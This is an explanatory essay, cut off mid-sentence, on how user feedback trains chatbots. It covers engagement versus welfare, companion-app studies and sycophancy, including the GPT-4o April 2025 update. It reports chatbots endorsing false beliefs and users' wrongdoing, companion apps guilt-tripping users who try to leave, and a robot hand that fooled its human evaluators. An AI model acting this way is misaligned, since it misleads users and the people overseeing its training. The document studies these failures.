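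The evidence is much stronger for planted faults than for real ones. When people checked a sample of the automated repair verdicts, their agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.81 for planted faults and 0.24 for real complaints. The test on real complaints also favours feedback by design, because a revision passes if it does what the user asked for, and only one of the revisers had that information. The user might also have been wrong, so some of the "unrepaired" answers that the judge preferred may have been the better ones.

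It is also easier to fix an answer after seeing the complaint than to learn to give a better first answer next time. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied self-distillation to 15,000 real interactions from another dataset, and Qwen3-8B got worse on all four of their tests. Its IFEval score fell from 82.6 to 79.8 and its MMLU-Pro score from 62.3 to 60.5. A biased judge can't explain those two declines, because a program checks IFEval answers and MMLU-Pro questions have known correct answers. Li and colleagues used different data and trained only a small set of added weights, so this wasn't an exact replication. But the result suggests that automated judges undervalue feedback and that the feedback is also noisy.

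### Feedback for one user or for everyone

A clear complaint can still be bad training data for a model that many people use. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. If a company trains on that reply, other people who ask for pasta may get vegan recipes too. Gemini 3 Flash classified only 47.9% of the real complaints as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and a human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of its labels. The other complaints include personal wishes, but some may be unusable.

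Li and colleagues built a method around this distinction. It splits each message into separate points and compares each one with the original request. Suppose someone asks for a short explanation, then replies that a fact is wrong, that a kitchen analogy would help and that they'd also like a poem. Any valid answer has to get the fact right, so that point is a fix. The analogy is an optional refinement, and the poem is a new request that gives no information about the first answer. In the real feedback that Qwen3-8B processed, 19% of the points were fixes, 43% were optional refinements and 38% were unusable.

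The method trains two sets of added weights. One learns the fixes by self-distillation and writes a draft. The other reads the request and the draft, and either leaves the draft alone or suggests a refinement. Together they raised Qwen3-8B's IFEval score from 82.6 to 86.4 and its AlpacaEval score from 44.5 to 47.7, while MMLU-Pro hardly changed. The training must include examples in which the right decision is to leave the draft alone. Without them, the IFEval score fell to 72.2, about 10 points below the original model's.

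This protects other users from the vegan recipe, but it doesn't help the vegan, because the second set of weights has no information about who is asking. PRELUDE, an earlier approach that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, stores each user's preferences separately. It learns from the edits a user makes to a draft, which directly show the text the user wanted. A language model infers a short description of the user's preferences from these edits, and the system adds it to the prompt for similar tasks later. The model's weights don't change, so one user's preferences can't affect the responses other users get.

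Self-distillation can also adapt a separate copy of a model to one user. In a test in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a simulated user wanted concise, casual answers suitable for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour. However, the same language model played the user and judged the answers, and it was told to comment only on the preferences being tested. In Li and colleagues' data, 97% of simulated users' first replies were relevant, specific and possible to act on, compared with 50% of real users', so a real person would probably need many more interactions to teach a model the same thing.

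## Why people's choices in the moment differ from what they value

Most of the feedback that live products collect is less direct than a user writing "No, I wanted a table." It consists of actions such as watching another video, sending another message or coming back the next morning. A system that treats these actions as rewards relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. This is a reasonable starting point, because people usually know their own interests better than a company does, but they also do things they wish they hadn't.

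*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without thinking. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach. A company that judges its product by engagement, meaning how much people use it, has the same problem as the host.

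### A model with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to benefit its users, so any harm in their model comes from misreading behaviour. The user views a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and two "selves" share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If that item appeals to it, the user continues to the next one. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to visit at all, and it correctly predicts how an average visit will go.

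The model has four parameters:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- $W$ is the cost of each step, meaning what the user could have got from spending that time elsewhere.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another. On average it wants $1/(1-q)$ items.
- $p$ is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

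Until the reflective self has had enough, each item brings a net benefit of $\bar v - W$. After that, the user stays only as long as each item hooks the impulsive self. This adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of them costs $W$ and brings nothing. The expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ of a visit are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

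If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero.

Suppose each wanted item is worth 2, each step costs 1, and the reflective self wants 5 items on average, so $q = 0.8$.

| Decisions that impulse controls | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 9 | 1 |
| 83.3% | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 14 | −4, so the user stays away |

When impulse controls 80% of decisions instead of none, sessions are 80% longer and the user gets 80% less benefit. Sessions are longest at 10 items, where the user gets no benefit from a visit. Beyond that point the user quits, so a company that measured only session length would see steady improvement until use suddenly fell to zero.

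Real users may not predict so accurately how a visit will go. Someone who keeps expecting a quick look but stays for 14 items would lose 4 on every visit, and the company would never see the collapse.

### When higher engagement helps

When impulse doesn't drive people's choices, longer sessions often mean happier users. In that case, if the company finds content that people want more of, and each item is worth as much as before, engagement and benefit to users both rise. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit when no content strongly tempts people to keep going and all of it has roughly equal value.

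Moreish items can also be more valuable, since a gripping video may be a better one. Suppose that in the example above an item's value rises steadily from 2 to 3 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. The net benefit then rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 when impulse controls 55% of decisions, and falls to zero at about 90%, where sessions are longest.

Engagement can also mislead when people aren't acting on impulse, because they may need longer to get what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads an answer over several replies would have the same effect.

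The following three changes to the original product, in which impulse controlled nothing, all lengthen the average session from 5 items to 9.

| Change | Items wanted | Value per item | Impulse controls | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| People want more of it | 9 | 2 | 0% | 9 | 9 |
| It is harder to stop | 5 | 2 | 80% | 9 | 1 |
| It takes longer to be useful | 9 | 1.3 | 0% | 9 | 2.7 |

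An A/B test on session length gives the same result for all three changes, and adding users only makes that result more precise. To tell the changes apart, the company could also count how many people visit at all, because in the model the reflective self makes that decision. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content has probably become harder to stop consuming. The company could also suggest a break during sessions, which would give people who were only hooked a chance to leave, while those who still want more will carry on.

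Return visits are a better sign than session length but still an imperfect one, like the retention figures that Meta used to choose hearts as a signal. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Meta screen new versions of an assistant before testing them on users. Their method relies partly on a classifier that predicts whether someone will start a new session within six hours. In 113 comparisons, it never predicted a clear rise in engagement where the later A/B test found a clear fall, or the reverse. But Li and colleagues warn that engagement is not user welfare, and that the six-hour measure can't show whether people return because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't. They recommend the method only for choosing which versions to test and leave launch decisions to A/B tests and human review, though the A/B tests also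 measure engagement.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

The model shows that engagement and benefit can diverge. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether they do in practice on Twitter, whose algorithm ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes.

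In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Comparing the two sets separates the algorithm's effect from the effect of people's decisions about whom to follow.

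| Outcome | Difference between the algorithm's tweets and the latest tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Users wanted tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Users wanted tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Author expressed anger | +0.47 |
| Author expressed hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader felt angry | +0.27 |
| Reader felt happy | +0.12 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one. Yet participants wanted the algorithm's tweets only very slightly more overall, and they wanted its political tweets less. The extra time was therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted, especially for political tweets.

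The audit doesn't prove that impulse was responsible. Someone might read an infuriating tweet because they think they ought to know about it, and still say they don't want more like it. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the audit captured their feeds at a single point in time.

Milli and colleagues then simulated an alternative feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of their roughly 20. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preference could therefore leave people with a more one-sided feed.

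This problem may be fixable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and the feed didn't become more one-sided. The algorithm also had only 20 tweets to choose from, about half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment in which an algorithm gave less prominence to toxic posts and extremely prolific posters. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

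### Quick and deliberate choices

If impulse is the problem, people should choose differently when they have time to think. Agan, Davenport and colleagues tested this in *Automating Automaticity* (2023) by asking 981 people to pick four films from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation carried a stranger's name, which the researchers assigned at random to suggest a race and gender. One group had five minutes, with a clock counting down in milliseconds, and was told that this wasn't long. The other had 15 minutes and was told that this was plenty.

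Agan and colleagues found that people in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone from their own group, compared with 1.4 points for people with more time. They then trained one recommendation algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, and the second ranked them about one place higher. Both algorithms learned the bias in people's choices, which was stronger when people had less time to think.

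A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave weaker support. Their choices tilted by 0.5 points when they were hurried and 0.8 points when they weren't, and neither tilt was statistically significant. The algorithm trained on hurried choices again showed the larger tilt (3.3 places against 1.9), but this is hard to attribute to hurried thinking because the choices themselves didn't show the pattern. Agan (2025) registered a follow-up with 3,200 participants, some of whom would have only one minute (*Automating Automaticity: Online Lab Experiments*).

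Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook. Its news feed, where people react quickly, ranked posts by friends of another race lower than users' stated interest in them justified. They found no such bias in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people consider more carefully. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive. Thinking longer also doesn't necessarily make people more open to others, since people's considered answers in the Twitter audit favoured their own political side.

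### Chatbots that people like, want and benefit from

Companies usually train chatbots on judgments of single replies or short conversations, but people use them for months. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether what people like at first goes on to benefit them. They adjusted the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed personal interest in the user. In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

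In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cool ones more. A reward model trained on ratings from first conversations would reward warmth more than twice as much as one trained on ratings from the twentieth. People found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

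People became more attached to the warm versions even as those versions lost some of their appeal. Their users were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap grew over the month. They were also more interested in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", a pattern also seen in addictions. About 23% of all participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern.

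The warm versions improved people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but this advantage faded. After four weeks, they had made no detectable difference, for better or worse, to emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People may still reasonably value an enjoyable chat that doesn't improve their health. Because the sessions were part of the study, the trial doesn't show how much people would have chosen to use each version.

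People may make a similar trade-off when they choose flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of participants chose a sycophantic chatbot over neutral and challenging ones, although using it lowered people's satisfaction with their real social lives.

People may follow a chatbot's advice without benefiting from it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. According to that study's title, the advice did not improve their well-being. In the paper's own five-day trial with 992 people, how useful users found a chatbot and how close they felt to it changed mostly through repeated use, and less because the chatbot had personal information about them. So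 even a sincere rating depends on how long someone has used the product.

The clearest case of engagement without value comes from companion apps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes an audit in which five of six apps responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. These tactics increased engagement. In the two-selves model, the reflective self had already decided to leave, so it didn't want the additional messages. A company that rewarded its chatbot for longer conversations could unintentionally teach it this behaviour.

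Not every companion chatbot is hard to give up. The same review describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

### Stated preferences and whose judgment counts

Companies can ask people what they want instead, but the answers can be wrong too. Some are aspirational, as when a person asks for documentaries and then happily watches comedies. Others are meant to sound respectable. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may say what they think will please a surveyor, although their own participants didn't know that the study was about discrimination. Surveys also take up people's time, so companies have far fewer survey answers than clicks. Milli and colleagues couldn't rule out that their participants got tired of answering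 questions about 20 tweets.

It is also not obvious that the reflective self's preferences should always take priority. Kleinberg and colleagues treat them as the user's actual preferences and give no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment. In their model, when impulse controls 80% of decisions, the user watches four extra items, which count only as a loss. If each of them gave pleasure worth 1, the net benefit would stay at 5 and the longer session would do no harm. We can't tell from behaviour which description is right, and Agan and colleagues accept that nobody can definitively know a person's "true" preferences.

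Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose using as the standard what a person would choose if they applied their most considered judgment to all the information available at the time. Taking people's choices at face value leaves their mistakes uncorrected, while steering everyone towards the same behaviour requires assumptions about what is good for all of them. The proposed standard leaves the decision with the user but requires more thought than a click or a hasty survey answer. If someone thinks it over and decides that an hour of silly videos was well spent, that hour counts as well spent under this standard.

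The most defensible standard for judging a feedback signal is what users would value on reflection, though nobody can measure this directly. A company can get closer to it by asking users later, when they know how things turned out. For example, a programmer could say after a month whether an edit was worth having. Even a considered answer covers only the user's own interests, not those of other people, such as the targets of a hostile tweet. It is also less trustworthy if the system has changed what the user wants.

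Because considered answers are scarce, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check engagement data rather than replace it. A company can keep learning from behaviour if the changes that raise engagement also tend to raise satisfaction in surveys, but it should rely less on engagement if those changes tend to lower satisfaction. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop using, and the company could help people leave sooner.

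## Why users reward agreement and flattery

People can sincerely give a wrong answer a high rating, even after careful thought, because it agrees with them. A chatbot is sycophantic when it tells users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, for example by accepting a false claim, abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, or praising a weak poem. Users can't easily correct this through feedback, because someone who believes the false claim thinks the chatbot got it right and may press thumbs-up.

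### How training enlarges a slight preference

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Shown one reply of each kind, raters choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model fits this by scoring agreement higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$. The policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty is

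$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

so training multiplies the odds of agreeing, which start at 1 to 4, by $e^{0.20/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Model agrees if 55% of choices favour agreement | Model agrees if 55% of choices favour correction |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 3% |
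| 0.05 | 93% | 0.5% |

Raters who are nearly indifferent can thus produce a model that almost always agrees or almost never does.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when, among the starting model's replies, agreeing ones have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under light optimisation, the condition is simply that agreeing replies have a higher average reward.

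Training can make a model correct users more often even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose the model has one way of agreeing and ten equally likely ways of correcting the user. Raters choose agreement over nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth is so clear that they choose agreement over it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. On the log-odds scale, however, its one large loss (−4.6) outweighs its nine small wins (+0.4 each), so corrections have the higher average reward and light training makes them more frequent. Conversely, a few sycophantic replies with extremely high rewards may have little effect under light optimisation but dominate under strong optimisation, so a test early in training can wrongly predict the effect of further training.

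Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's answer, and had a language model write 64 replies endorsing the user's error and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies. On the other prompts, which were the majority, the same procedure made agreement rarer. Optimising a model against these reward models would therefore make it worse on about a third of such prompts.

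Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone with a misconception will mistake a reply that agrees with it for the correct one. They didn't test this. If they are right, ratings from live products are especially prone to this bias, since the users are the raters.

They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief. In the example above, subtracting 0.20 would keep the rate of agreement at 20%. The correction requires a detector that recognises both the false belief and the endorsement, and a policy trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. The correction also leaves the model as sycophantic as it was before training.

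### What people's comparisons reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) presented evidence that human feedback contributes to sycophancy. They tested five assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

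To look for a cause, they took 15,000 pairs of replies from data that Anthropic had used to train reward models. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and used a regression on those features to predict which reply people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points, so the 55% in the example above is realistic.

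Sharma and colleagues then wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a convincing sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure probably reflects more than a preference for agreement, because the bare corrections gave no details and each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up, which made their job harder, but they also weren't the people who held the misconceptions.

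A weakness of such regressions is that agreeing with a user is often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, addressed this by labelling whether each user's claim was valid before grading the replies. For three public collections of comparisons, they calculated how much more often the more agreeable reply was chosen than the less agreeable one.

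| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Sharma and colleagues used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of choices by crowdworkers. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on replies to their own questions. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

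The preference for agreement is weak, and much of it appears where agreement is warranted, which counts against the simple explanation that people just like flattery. But a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could still learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with invalid claims. The large figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the prediction of Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, although the collections also differ in their instructions, their topics and the models that wrote the replies.

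### Advice that takes the user's side

Many questions people ask chatbots, such as who was at fault in an argument, have no answer to look up. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often, on average, than people did.

One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had blamed the poster every time, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes an exchange about someone who had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable"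 and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. The 51% somewhat overstates the models' bias, because the test included only posters judged to be in the wrong, so every mistaken verdict counted as sycophancy.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the Reddit community had blamed the person asking, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Compared with the critical replies, the endorsing ones had these effects:

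| Outcome | Imagined disputes | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | 9% to 15% higher across the three experiments | |

Participants also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. The experiments mostly recorded intentions, but Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Seventy-five percent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

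The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot partly because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the instructions for the live chats. The sycophantic chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than a balanced adviser would be. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the live chats, so some participants in the sycophantic group may have been right to feel justified.

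The difference in ratings is small considering how different the two chatbots were. In the live chats, it was about half a point on a seven-point scale. But even a small difference is enough to influence training if it is consistent.

### How users rated disempowering conversations

Anthropic has looked for similar patterns in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation potentially disempowering if it could lead the user to form false beliefs (reality distortion), make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

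Anthropic reported that severe potential for distortion was rare: about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases. Reality distortion most often came from sycophantic validation. In one pattern, users who suspected a conspiracy against them offered technical glitches and coincidences as proof, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED".

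The ratings come from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of distortion and in every subject area.

Some conversations also showed signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting having sent a message Claude drafted. Where these signs concerned actions or value judgments, ratings were below average, partly because expressions of regret were among the signs the classifier looked for. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still held them and so had no regrets, and they gave above-average ratings.

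These data show that low ratings can't be relied on to reveal disempowering replies. They don't prove that such replies caused the high ratings, because people choose whether to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On prompts written to invite disempowering replies, it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

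### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a live product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of rewards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

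Before release, the combined model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It had to decide whether the testers' unease alone was enough reason to hold back the update, and it released the update because users had responded well.

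The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI knew what it had changed, what its tests had shown and why it went ahead, but it was less sure what had caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that several of the changes may have contributed together. It believed they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

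The explanation is plausible because a modest change in weights can reverse which response training favours. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.3 higher than agreement, and the thumbs reward scores agreement 1 point higher than a correction. The correction's combined score is 0.04 higher with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but agreement's is 0.09 higher with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.05, training with the first weights makes it agree about 10% of the time, and training with the second about 60%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its own. At Meta, a larger weight on hearts similarly lowered the chatbot's helpfulness scores.

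The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured users' thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used the product. If users gave flattery a thumbs-up, the same kind of error that distorted the training would also have improved the test results.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In a shorter, earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret. It would do less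 for people like the Claude users who remained pleased with the false beliefs they had adopted. (Whether thumbs ratings should serve as a reward at all is a separate question.)

### Sycophancy in newer models

Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next but hasn't disappeared. But over the year to late 2025, potentially disempowering conversations became more common among those that users rated. Anthropic doesn't know why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or fewer people may have submitted ratings to complain about simple failures as models improved.

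In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues published a comparison of 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement, for instance through flattery, hostility or emotional pressure. The models agreed when they should have objected in 0.18% to 47.88% of replies, with some Claude models close to zero. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which all have successors now. The messages were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't measure how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use. But the wide range suggests that training a chatbot to please people doesn't inevitably lead to a high rate.

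Models gave in most often to users who seemed least open to disagreement. The average rate was 34.2% when the message signalled that the user didn't want to hear objections and 14.0% when it signalled that they did. A user who resists correction is probably more likely to give it a low rating.

Information about the user made matters worse. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message, unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models were apparently using what they knew about the user to guess what that person wanted to hear. (Training can also teach a model to single out users who are easy to influence, which is a different problem.)

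### Telling warmth apart from false agreement

Users may rightly value warmth. Someone who has just lost a job may want comfort before advice, and agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. If every pleasing reply counted as sycophantic, training against sycophancy would produce a cold or argumentative chatbot, and users would be right to rate it badly.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for a challenge or a qualification. Their grader puts claims about faith and personal experience in separate categories instead of labeling them true or false, and it counts strongly challenging a valid claim as a different kind of error. On 299 examples, the grader matched the majority verdict of three human judges 92% of the time, although all three were among the paper's authors.

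In one of their studies with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues tested tone separately from content by having GPT-4o rewrite both the endorsing and the critical replies in the tone of a close friend. Endorsement changed how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, whatever the tone. The friendly tone had no significant effect on either. A chatbot can therefore be kind to someone while telling them that they owe an apology, and a company that wants to reduce sycophancy doesn't have to make its product cold.

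Warmth and sycophancy are harder to separate during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests one way this could happen. They asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for 20 attractive-sounding values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. For "social harmony", Claude wrote that the grader should favour replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

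They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an automated grader that followed either these instructions or instructions favouring the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained for the attractive value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap had been only 0.3 points after ten steps, and by the end it was in the same direction for all 20 values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause it. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. A grader can be told to reward a kind tone only when the content is right, but a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked the tone, the agreement or the answer.

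## When users are polite or cannot see the result

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI were training a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by having people judge its movements on video. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp even though it wasn't holding anything. The evaluators honestly judged what they saw, but the picture didn't make clear where the hand was. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues.

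A person's reaction can't reflect information they don't have, so users may thank an assistant for a failure they can't see. Someone who rates a chatbot's summary of a web page often hasn't read the page, and someone who asks an assistant to change a flight sees its message but not the airline's database. Collecting more ratings from people in the same position doesn't help, because they all lack the same information. Users who know that an attempt failed may also thank the assistant out of politeness, which gives the learner the same misleading feedback.

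### Feedback based on a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when the learner ignores the limits of what people see. In their model, an agent passes through a sequence of situations $\vec{s}$, which has a total reward $G(\vec{s})$. The person sees only some observations $\vec{o}$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$ about what happened. They then choose between behaviours as in the Bradley–Terry model, but according to the total reward they expect given that belief. A learner that assumes they saw everything will therefore infer

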